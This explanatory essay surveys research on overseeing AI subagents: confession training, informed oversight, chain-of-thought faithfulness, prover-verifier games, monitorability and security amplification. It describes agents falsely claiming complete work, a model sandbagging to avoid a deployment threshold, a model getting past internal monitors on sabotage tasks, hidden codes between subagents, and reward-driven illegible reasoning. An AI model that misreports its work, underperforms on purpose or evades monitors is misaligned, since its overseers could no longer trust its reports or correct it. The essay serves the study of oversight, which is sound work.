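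By the same argument, training favors denial when misconduct is hard to spot. Suppose a worker skips page 212 of the medical record. If a denial gets past the judge 99% of the time, and the judge understands and accepts an honest admission only 95% of the time, the model does better by denying it. Word counts are easy to check once someone points out the problem, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with subtler failures.

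Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training, and found that the trained model was generally more likely to admit that bad behaviour had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model had read that a score above 50% would stop its deployment. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues count most of these cases as borderline. They also warn that a model may confess honestly about whatever its overseers ask while leaving out what the overseers never thought to ask about, as the indifferent worker did with the allergy.

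A smaller amount of training can also have broad effects. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) fine-tuned models on 770 examples of admitting factual mistakes. When questioned, the models then almost always admitted to hidden objectives too, even when instructed not to. However, these objectives came from the system prompt, and models may find it harder to report objectives they acquired in training.

### Knowing what the subagent knows

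All these signals weaken when the worker knows something the overseer doesn't. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. The overseer has to know enough about what the worker knows to score its action properly.

An overseer who is more intelligent than an agent can't always judge the agent's work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an example with a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The agent must output a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The agent can choose such an input and compute the output, but the overseer, who sees only the output, can't tell whether it did so.

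One attempted fix is to let her see the agent's thought process. If the agent shows her the input, she can run the function herself. But the same source reverses the example, so that the agent has to *avoid* strings of that kind by choosing one at random, and seeing the string doesn't prove that the choice was random. The pharmacist has the same difficulty. She can check a worker's report of an antifungal on page 212 by opening that page, but no single page can confirm a report that nothing in the record interacts with the drug.

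Researchers have tried rewarding the worker for revealing what it knows. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* considers a worker that earns the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. But a good explanation may lower the rating. A worker that skipped half the record might gain 0.3 points for explaining this and lose 0.5 points on its answer, so it would do better to stay vague. Confession training avoids this conflict by rewarding the answer and the confession separately.

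*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* relies on rare but severe penalties. Suppose a false answer gains one point if unnoticed, and the pharmacist rereads one record in a hundred. If she deducts 100 points whenever she catches a false answer, the expected gain from lying is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01 points, so lying lowers the subagent's expected score. This requires some chance of detection, however small. It would also punish honest mistakes just as heavily unless she can tell them from lies.

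The general problem is still open. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show after various actions. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that everything looks fine whatever is happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, and the problem is how to train it to tell people.

Ordinary marking doesn't train a worker to be honest. One worker might report what it knows, while another reports what the pharmacist would conclude from the evidence in front of her. Their answers are the same wherever she can check them. Where their answers differ, she gives the marks to the second worker because its answer matches her own conclusion.

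Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity. *MCAIR* (2026) does this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on that activity, to look for false reports that a task is complete. People labelled the examples for its main experiments, so the probes learn from cases where a person could tell whether the report was true. Nobody can be sure that the probes also work in cases that people can't judge.

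### Was this a good way to split the question?

Someone also has to choose the subquestions, and a system that goes beyond its human examples has to learn to choose them better. One way to teach this is to ask the system itself, "Was X a good way to factor question Y?", and use the answer as a reward. Vaniver thinks this is one of the core reasons to expect the approach to work, but also that it probably won't work, because there is no ground truth for the answer.

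His example is the number of golf balls that fit in a Boeing 737, which anyone with enough golf balls could check. Finding out which style of thinking gives the best estimates of such things is much harder. A system that always divides drug questions by organ, and so never asks about allergies, will probably judge that dividing by organ is a good approach. It can try very different styles, but there are too many to explore without a lot of computation. Otherwise, it can approve the style it already uses.

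Knowing the final answer isn't enough to tell which split caused a mistake. Two styles of thinking may also each work well alone but fail when mixed, so small changes might never lead from one to the other. Vaniver fears that the system is "rolling the dice" each time it makes a big change in how it thinks, because earlier versions may not understand the new style and the new version would be judging itself.

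Vaniver doubts that testing splits on questions with known answers would use data and computation well enough to stay competitive. The loan experiment shows another difficulty, since the cheating returned when the summary was rewarded for its results.

The best reply is probably for the overseer to learn from past results instead of scoring each split by its result. The pharmacist could study a hundred closed cases, notice that the bad decisions often followed lists without a question about allergies, and add that question to the manual. Her approval would then draw on experience without depending on how the present case turns out. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this kind of effort, and suggest that deciding what to approve could involve whole research projects. Their result with noisy approval also suggests that her judgement needn't be very accurate. But their noise was random, whereas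 a blind spot biases every judgement in the same direction, so Vaniver's objection still has force for problems with no closed cases to study.

### Do deployed agents report their work accurately?

Commercial agents give some idea of what current training produces. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reported that the agents he used often oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. One agent ran a script to set up new machines, saw errors showing that the script had failed, and told him the task was done. When he asked agents directly whether they had completed all their instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

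Separate reviewers helped, but not reliably. Agents sometimes gave their own reviewer subagents instructions that led to gentler reviews. Agents also persuaded some reviewers through their write-ups that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

Greenblatt's experience was mostly with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, on unusually difficult, hard-to-check tasks, often with agents running alone for a long time. He expects fewer problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He hadn't seen these models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way, although he describes an agent falsely entering a required statement that it had completed a checklist. He blames learned habits more than deliberate sabotage. He gave a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced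 within a year, and a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured something similar. They asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked from the transcripts whether anything from each file had reached the agent. A single distinctive line was enough. Of 1,140 runs:

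- 366 covered every file;
- 152 left files out and admitted it;
- 213 left files out without disclosing the gap;
- 409 left files out and claimed a complete review.

About 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers planted, while runs that covered every file missed 32%.

Requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of files covered, but it didn't make the reports more honest. Depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete didn't disclose the gap. A lead agent may sometimes pass on a false report in good faith, since it may not have seen what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote documentation in which Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

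The researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of finished work, but they didn't test this. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The study has only five scenarios, which the researchers deliberately made demanding and developed mainly by testing Claude Opus, so the rates don't carry over to agents in general.

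In more ordinary use, the rate is lower but still high. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports sampled from real conversations with developers and found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. Its definition of unfaithful includes claims that go beyond the evidence, so some of the claims it counted may be true, and others may be honest mistakes. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every instruction because each one began with a comment.

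None of these rates separates dishonesty from carelessness. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) comes closer to doing so. In its experiments, a planted file could take the place of a legitimate software module and run unwanted code. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of those trials, but mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports. In three of those 13 reports, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times.

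An overseer who has the records can catch much of this. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with what the agent did beforehand. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 percentage points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector depends on a log of commands and results, so it would catch a worker who falsely claims to have opened page 212, but not one who read the page, recognised the danger and kept quiet, leaving no trace of having noticed.

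## What makes messages between subagents legible, and do they stay so?

A log can show the pharmacist which pages of the record a worker opened, but she has to rely on the worker's messages to learn how it interpreted them. Andreas Stuhlmüller, a co-founder of Ought, calls reasoning authentic when it is legible, complete and causally responsible for the conclusion. Legible reasoning is easy to understand and check. Complete reasoning includes everything that affected the answer. Reasoning is causally responsible if the worker gave its answer because of the steps in that reasoning, and would have answered differently if a step had come out differently.

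Suppose the fourth worker replies, "The record lists five medicines. I looked up each one, and none of them slows the removal of this drug." Whether this reply is authentic depends on what the worker did.

| What the worker did | Legible | Complete | Causally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up all five medicines and found nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looked them up, had doubts about one, and went along with a doctor's note that called the combination "probably fine" | Yes | No | Partly |
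| Guessed "no" from the patient's age and wrote the explanation afterwards | Yes | No | No |
| Looked up all five, but sent forty pages of notes in its own abbreviations instead of the two sentences | No | Yes | Yes |

The pharmacist reads the same two sentences in the first three cases, so she can't tell them apart by reading more carefully.

Stuhlmüller sees factored cognition as a way to enforce the two conditions that a reader can't check from the text alone. A worker that receives only a list of medicines can't use the doctor's note, and whoever combines the workers' answers has little besides those answers to work from. He also wants the results to be at least as good as those of a system trained end to end, since few people would use authentic reasoning if its results were much worse.

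### Does isolation make reasoning more faithful?

Anthropic tested this idea in 2023. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compared three ways for a language model to reason before it answers:

- **Chain of thought.** The model writes out its reasoning step by step, then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes a series of subquestions and answers them as it goes, all in one context.
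- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes subquestions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the original question. The model can then ask further subquestions that build on those answers. At the end, it receives the original question with all the subanswers and chooses a final answer.

One question was whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. In factored decomposition, the copy that gives the size of the pouch doesn't know that the original question is about Scooby Doo, much as the worker who read the kidney tests didn't know which drug was involved.

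Nobody can look up a model's true reasoning and compare it with what the model wrote, so researchers tested indirectly whether the written reasoning caused the answer. They cut the reasoning short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. They also planted a mistake in one step, let the model continue from there, and checked whether its answer changed. If an answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

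Two more tests came closer to measuring whether the model's stated reasoning was complete. In one, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked what the model thought. In the other, the correct choice in every worked example was "A". The researchers never saw the model mention either influence in its reasoning, so any fall in accuracy suggested that something unstated had affected the answer.

The model shared its base with Claude 1.3, and the team used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections.

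| | Chain of thought | Chain-of-thought decomposition | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means that the model needed more of it) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |
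| Accuracy lost when every example's answer was "A" | 1.2 points | 2.8 points | None (a gain of 2.1) |

Factored decomposition did best on every test of faithfulness, although the methods differed little on the "A" test and the researchers attributed the gain of 2.1 points to noise. The suggested-answer test is the most informative, because chain-of-thought decomposition lost more accuracy on it than ordinary chain of thought, despite using the same question-and-answer format as factored decomposition. The protection therefore seems to come from hiding the hint rather than from the format. If the pharmacist reveals that she expects the drug to be fine, a worker asked only whether page 212 mentions an antifungal won't know about it.

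Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points, probably because the model sees the hint both when it writes the subquestions and when it combines the answers. It can disregard subanswers that don't fit.

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, but 2.1 points more accurate than the same model answering directly after worked examples. Some subquestions were unintelligible without the original question, which the copy answering them didn't have, and the model sometimes kept generating them again without fixing them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't know whether further training would close the gap with chain of thought. They also tested only one model, on questions far easier than a difficult drug case.

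A model that changes its answer after a planted mistake is relying on its stated reasoning, which the test rewards, but it is also passing the mistake on. If the fourth worker gets a medicine wrong, the pharmacist might prefer a colleague who notices that the reply looks odd to one who faithfully builds on it. When a model keeps its answer, it may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have recovered from the mistake in later steps.

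Developers have since mostly taken a different approach. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) describes the dominant method as having a model write a long stretch of reasoning before it answers, and training it largely on whether the final answer is correct. This method gives up the isolation between subagents, and nobody scores whether the reasoning is clear.

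### Training a model to convince a weaker one

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions hard to read, even when nobody wants that. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school arithmetic problems. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later in training they became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did this well with solutions from the starting model, but were slower and less accurate with solutions from later in training.

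The team's remedy was a game with three roles:

- The **verifier** is a small model that estimates whether a solution is correct.
- The **helpful prover** earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The **sneaky prover** earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

Both provers are the same large model with different instructions. In each round, the team trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the provers of earlier rounds, using the known answers as labels, and then trained the provers against it. The sneaky prover is meant to expose the verifier's weaknesses so that the next verifier can learn from them.

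Write $v(x,z)$ for the verifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that solution $z$ to problem $x$ is correct. The game aims for two properties:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and $v(x,z) = 1$.
- *Soundness*: for every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write, $v(x,z) = 0$.

Completeness here means that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct work, and is unrelated to Stuhlmüller's condition. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a stable outcome with the verifier moving first exactly when both properties can hold, provided that the provers can follow every possible fixed strategy. Real models can't, so training only approximates this.

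The reward that worked best depends on $V'$, which is how far the verifier's score for a solution lies above the average for a batch of solutions to the same problem:

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the answer doesn't suit the role} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

For example, the helpful prover earns 0.6 for a correct solution that the verifier scores 0.6 above average, and loses 0.6 for an equally convincing wrong one. But it loses 1 for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than average, so it does worse with a right answer that the verifier can't follow than with a wrong one that fools it. The team chose this reward because training went less well when they prioritized correctness. The choice probably also explains part of the method's loss of accuracy.

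Human readers benefited even though they took no part in the training. Over the rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. Those solutions eventually became as easy to judge as the starting model's, while the prover solved many more problems. But the contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. Early sneaky solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single error in translating words into an equation. This last result comes from a pilot study that the team describes as having design flaws.

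The verifier has to be much weaker than the prover, but not too weak. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training went well when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two were the same size, the provers' solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect this is because a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, although they couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

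The helpful prover reached about 60% accuracy, against 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) splits the work between two models to try to avoid it. A solver learns to find correct answers by any method. A translator then learns to rewrite each solution so that a small verifier can check it, without changing the answer. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar.

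On 1,024 arithmetic problems, accuracy was 57.0% for the solver and 56.9% for the translated solutions, but only 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the original game. They used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. They noticed that the translations became shorter and better organised, but didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

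The translator's explanation can't be the reason for the solver's answer, because the solver fixes the answer before the translator starts writing. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps that answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached it. In arithmetic this hardly matters, because a reader who can follow every step of a valid solution doesn't need to know how anyone found it. Kirchner and colleagues explicitly separate legibility from an account of the model's own reasoning.

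In the drug question, the pharmacist can look up a line that the worker quotes, but she can't easily check a report that nothing in the record interacts with the drug. For that report, she wants to know whether the worker really read the record, and she can't learn that from a translator's polished explanation.

Both versions of the game also need problems with known answers, so the game may be more useful for teaching a model a clear style on easy problems, in the hope that it keeps that style on hard ones. Kirchner and colleagues didn't test whether it would, since they used one collection of school problems.

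### Why plain language might not last

Even if subagents start out writing clearly, later training could change how they write. Vaniver expected that comparing subagents with humans would discourage hidden codes, because a subagent that acted on a hidden code would answer differently from a person and lose points.

The expected size of this penalty depends on how often developers compare workers' answers with a human's. Suppose a hidden meaning in one worker's reply helps a second worker earn an extra 0.2 points per question from a reward for results. If developers check one answer in four and deduct a point for each mismatch, the expected loss is 0.25 points, so using the code lowers the total reward. If they check one in ten, the expected loss is 0.1 points, so using the code raises it. A system trained first to imitate people and then on rewards for results moves from the first case towards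 the second.

More frequent comparisons won't always help either. Once the second worker is supposed to do better than a person, developers can't deduct a point every time it disagrees with a person, because that would penalise the improvement they want. The argument is weak at that stage, which fits the loan experiment, where a reward for results led a model to pass on information about nationality in ordinary English.

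Vaniver's argument also applies only to codes. The arithmetic model had no recipient for a code and no information to conceal, but its writing still became unreadable because its reward didn't depend on clarity. An overseer can notice this kind of drift more easily than a code, because she can see that she doesn't understand the text.

### How readable is the reasoning of current models?

Earlier measures of legibility mostly had people or strong AI models rate a piece of reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues instead measured whether weaker models could use it, which is closer to the position of an overseer who is less capable than her workers. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning from twelve open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They showed two small models increasingly long openings of each piece, from the first few per cent to the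 whole, and asked them to finish the problem.

If $\mu(x)$ is the small models' accuracy after they have seen the first $x$ per cent, and $X$ is the set of cut-off points, the main score is the average:

$$\text{transfer utility} = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

With four cut-off points and accuracies of 40%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the score would be the average, 62.5%. Reasoning that states the answer in its first line would score very well, so the researchers also measured how evenly the help is spread across the reasoning, and checked that the rankings stayed similar when they removed the parts where the correct answer had already appeared.

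Across the twelve models, accuracy and helpfulness to weaker readers correlated at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but came eleventh for helping weaker readers. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 came third and fourth in accuracy, at about 70% each, and first and third for helping weaker readers. These results only partly support Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the best-performing and most efficient models rank lowest.

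Those two models write long, repetitive replies. Gemma-3-12B used 686 tokens (words or parts of words) on average and came seventh. A strong model probably leaves out steps that are obvious to it but that a weak reader needs. The shortest reply therefore isn't always the easiest for the pharmacist to check, although there is a limit to how much she can read.

The measure predicted fairly well whether weak models could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it did less well on reasoning that depends on facts, as most of her drug question does. Roytburg and colleagues left out the leading commercial models because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning. A reader of such a summary is in the same position as a reader of Kim and Lee's translations.

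### Monitorability

Reasoning can be readable and still leave out what an overseer needs to know. OpenAI tracks this as monitorability, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitorability therefore depends largely on how completely the reasoning covers what a monitor is looking for.

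The chain of thought is valuable for monitoring because models have often used it to write down plans to misbehave. OpenAI reported in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading the chain of thought could catch far more misbehaviour than watching actions and outputs alone, but warned that this advantage might not survive changes in training or further scaling. The company later released its tests so that other developers could report comparable results.

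The outlook for legibility was fairly good in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to change how they reasoned when told to. A model that can't control what it writes while thinking will find it hard to keep a plan out of the text.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra's monitorability had fallen compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being noticed, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. Astra's model card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI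 admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may therefore be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, some of that drop could come from the fall in monitorability if the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought.

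OpenAI's later research suggests that the fall wasn't unique to Astra. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text in their initial training also reason better without writing, and some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over what models write. OpenAI's researchers call both measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

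Giving a model more control over its reasoning doesn't necessarily help it evade monitors. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the research, models with more control were no better at this in some of the tests. The summary also mentions earlier OpenAI work in which a fairly small model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computation. A developer could choose to pay for the extra computation, but the cost would be large for one that handles millions of requests.

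Part of the case for splitting the drug question among a tree of workers is that each step is too small to hide much thinking. That becomes less true if models get better at reasoning without writing, because a worker answering the same short question could then do more reasoning that the pharmacist never sees.

### Should developers grade the reasoning?

OpenAI tries not to penalise a model for bad content in its chain of thought. A model that loses points for writing "I'll skip this page" can avoid the penalty by reading the page, or by skipping it without saying so. A grader that can't tell whether the model read the page gives both the same reward.

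*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out OpenAI's September 2026 training guidelines. Under these guidelines, developers should keep a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Graders accidentally saw the reasoning during the training of some recent OpenAI models.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI studied the effects of mistakenly grading models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. The evidence made it less worried about those incidents, but it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would damage monitorability, and it kept its policy. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis.

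This policy looks hard to combine with process-based supervision, which rewards steps that the overseer endorses. One way to combine them is to have each worker send its private working to monitors, with no effect on its reward, and write a separate message to the pharmacist, who can grade it for clarity. Kirchner and colleagues favour a separation like this, partly because training directly on a model's chain of thought might encourage the model to hide its intentions.

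But the private working can become unreadable even when it isn't graded. In the arithmetic experiment, rewarding correct answers was enough to make it unreadable. Developers can either grade the working, which may make it less honest, or leave it ungraded, which may make it less clear. Leaving it ungraded seems better, because an overseer can see when text has become unreadable and stop relying on it.

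### Messages without words

Text is a slow way for two models to communicate. Models represent information internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To send a message, a model has to turn these vectors into tokens one at a time, and the recipient has to turn the tokens back into vectors. Some researchers have proposed that agents pass the vectors to each other directly, which would save the sender the time spent writing and the recipient at least some of the time spent reading.

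Vectors can also carry more information than tokens. A model that chooses among 131,072 tokens conveys at most 17 bits with each one, since $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, or about 3,900 times as much. A model won't use all of that capacity, but a worker that is unsure between two readings of a blood test could pass on its uncertainty in detail instead of just writing "probably".

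The overseer can no longer read the message. This violates the honesty criterion, which requires plain language. Vaniver's argument also loses its basis, because nobody can give a person a list of 4,096 numbers and ask how they would have replied, so there is no human answer to compare with the worker's. For the same reason, the pharmacist can't replace a worker she distrusts with a colleague and see whether the result changes.

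If she asked each worker to send a written version alongside the vector, she could read the text, but the recipient would act on the vector, not the text. Probes like those used to detect false reports might recover part of the vector's content, though she would have to know what to look for. For a short message, such as a yes or no about one medicine, the time saved by sending a vector hardly seems worth the trouble. Sending one is more tempting when one worker has read hundreds of pages and another needs the result.

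A related change may already be happening inside single models. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which can run information through the same layers repeatedly before the model writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to measure and report monitorability.

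Plain language also helps only if the subagents use the channel that the overseer reads. OpenAI tests its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from.

Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on limits to how far they scale their models. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would commit to stay below each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, and he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as one example of a suitable milestone.

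## How much should one subagent be allowed to see?

A worker that is honest and writes clearly can still go wrong because of something it reads. Suppose someone has slipped into the medical record an advertisement so persuasive that any worker who reads it will vouch for the drug, whatever the tests show. The pharmacist could lower this risk by showing each worker less of the record. But a worker that sees less also understands less, and at some point its answers stop being useful.

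### High and low bandwidth

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of overseer in amplification. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question, reads as much of the input as she has time for, and can look at anything her workers send back. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite list, and this limit applies to both the question she receives and the replies to her subquestions. She can pass anything else along without looking at it. The workers have the same limit because amplification trains them to imitate her.

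The pharmacist has had high bandwidth so far. Saunders had pictured amplification as high-bandwidth too, until Christiano's writing on security convinced him that Christiano was mostly counting on the low-bandwidth version. This made Saunders more nervous about whether amplification would work. He also warns against treating Christiano's optimism as further support for high-bandwidth oversight, which already seems plausible because it resembles ordinary teamwork. Christiano is mainly optimistic about the low-bandwidth version.

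### The security argument

Christiano distinguishes two ways in which a cooperative worker might turn against the group. It might do so by chance, say on one day in a million, and consulting several copies helps with that. Or it might receive an attack, a sequence of messages that makes it stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotage, a threat, or an odd input that happens to make the worker fail. Extra copies don't help against an attack, because ten copies that read the same argument will all fail in the same way. A corrupted worker can also pass the attack on to others.

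Security amplification is the problem of combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano's argument that this is possible goes as follows:

1. Give every question a complexity. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single worker.
2. Split questions into simpler ones until they are too simple to split any further. Let $k_0$ be the complexity at which this happens.
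3. Suppose that $k_0$ is less than $k_A$. Then the simplest questions are all safe.
4. When the group receives a question at least as complex as $k_A$, it breaks the question into pieces below $k_A$, so no worker ever takes in anything complex enough to be an attack.
5. An attack on the group therefore has to be more complex than an attack on one worker. A group made of such groups is harder still to attack, and so on, until nobody could feasibly construct an attack.

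Most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. Someone has to find a way to split questions that always produces simpler ones, $k_0$ has to be below $k_A$, and the group has to stay cooperative whenever all its members do. The method also only removes weaknesses that the workers inherited from people, not others that a model may acquire in training.

### Measuring the complexity of a question

To define complexity, Christiano imagines picking a question at random. He might type a random string, or think of something that happened to him and ask about it. He also allows for every other way of picking a question that isn't actively malicious. Half the time, he picks a question by one of these methods and then takes a random subquestion that would come up in answering it. If $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that this process produces the question $Q$, its complexity is

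$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits. A question that comes up once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits.

A subquestion $Q'$ is simpler than its parent $Q$ if it is more likely to come up. Suppose that $Q'$ could have come from any of several parents $Q_1, Q_2, \dots$, and that each parent has $N$ subquestions. Then

$$\mu(Q') \ge \frac{1}{2N} \sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

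The factor of 2 is there because the process only looks for subquestions half the time. So $Q'$ is sure to be simpler than $Q$ if $Q$ has less than $1/(2N)$ of the total probability of all possible parents. This means someone who sees only the subquestion shouldn't be able to guess which question it came from. With 16 subquestions, the threshold is $1/32 = 2^{-5}$, so each subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

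Christiano's example is "When did [a] happen?", which might help to settle whether some event caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In the drug case, "Does this line mention an antifungal?" might come from a hundred different questions. If each has a probability of one in a million, or about 19.9 bits, the subquestion has a probability of at least 100/32 in a million, or at most 18.3 bits. If only 20 questions could have led to it, the formula wouldn't guarantee any reduction. "Could anything in this record make this drug dangerous for someone with bad kidneys?" nearly repeats its parent question, so a worker who receives it is hardly safer than the pharmacist.

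Christiano says this can't be the right definition, and he expects that a better one exists. Still, the definition shows that isolating a worker takes more than giving it a short question, because even a short question can reveal what the rest of the tree is doing.

### How little is safe?

Christiano feels fairly safe relying on 100 million ($10^8$) questions to contain no attack, and fairly unsafe relying on $10^{30}$. He doesn't know where in between the attacks would start. Saunders worked out roughly what a worker could see under each limit:

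| | $10^8$ possible inputs | $10^{30}$ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information | About 27 bits | About 100 bits |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000 words | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The limits allow the most words for typical English because much of it is predictable. "Does anything in #1 slow the removal of #2?" has nine words, so it just fits under the lower limit. The pharmacist's own job is harder to fit because the original question and the four answers she received come to 32 words, including several numbers, which are less predictable than ordinary prose. Even this simplified case is therefore in the range where Christiano is unsure.

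The lower figure is based on what people could test. Someone who writes a question every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, so ten people produce about 2 million. Christiano suspects that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. At 50 times, the ten people would do as well as a random search of 100 million questions. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, such as an AI researcher who has heard about all the known problems. If they did, he suspects the overseer could learn to resist it.

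Saunders points out that a worker with so few possible inputs, whether a person or a model, could be replaced by a list of what it would do with each one. At 30 seconds per entry, writing a list of 100 million entries would take about 400 years of full-time work, which is feasible for a large company. If copies of this list replaced the workers, all the intelligence would have to come from how the copies pass messages to each other. Anyone who doubts that a huge number of copies could design a transit system this way should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

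### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for splitting questions this finely is called meta-execution. Instead of asking one worker what to do, the system has many workers carry out the decision in tiny steps. They work on messages, each of which is a piece of text with pointers to other messages or to workers. A worker who receives a message sees the text but not what the pointers lead to. It can then do one of four things:

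- follow a pointer and look at what is there;
- create a new worker;
- send a message to a worker and read the reply;
- write its own reply, which ends its job.

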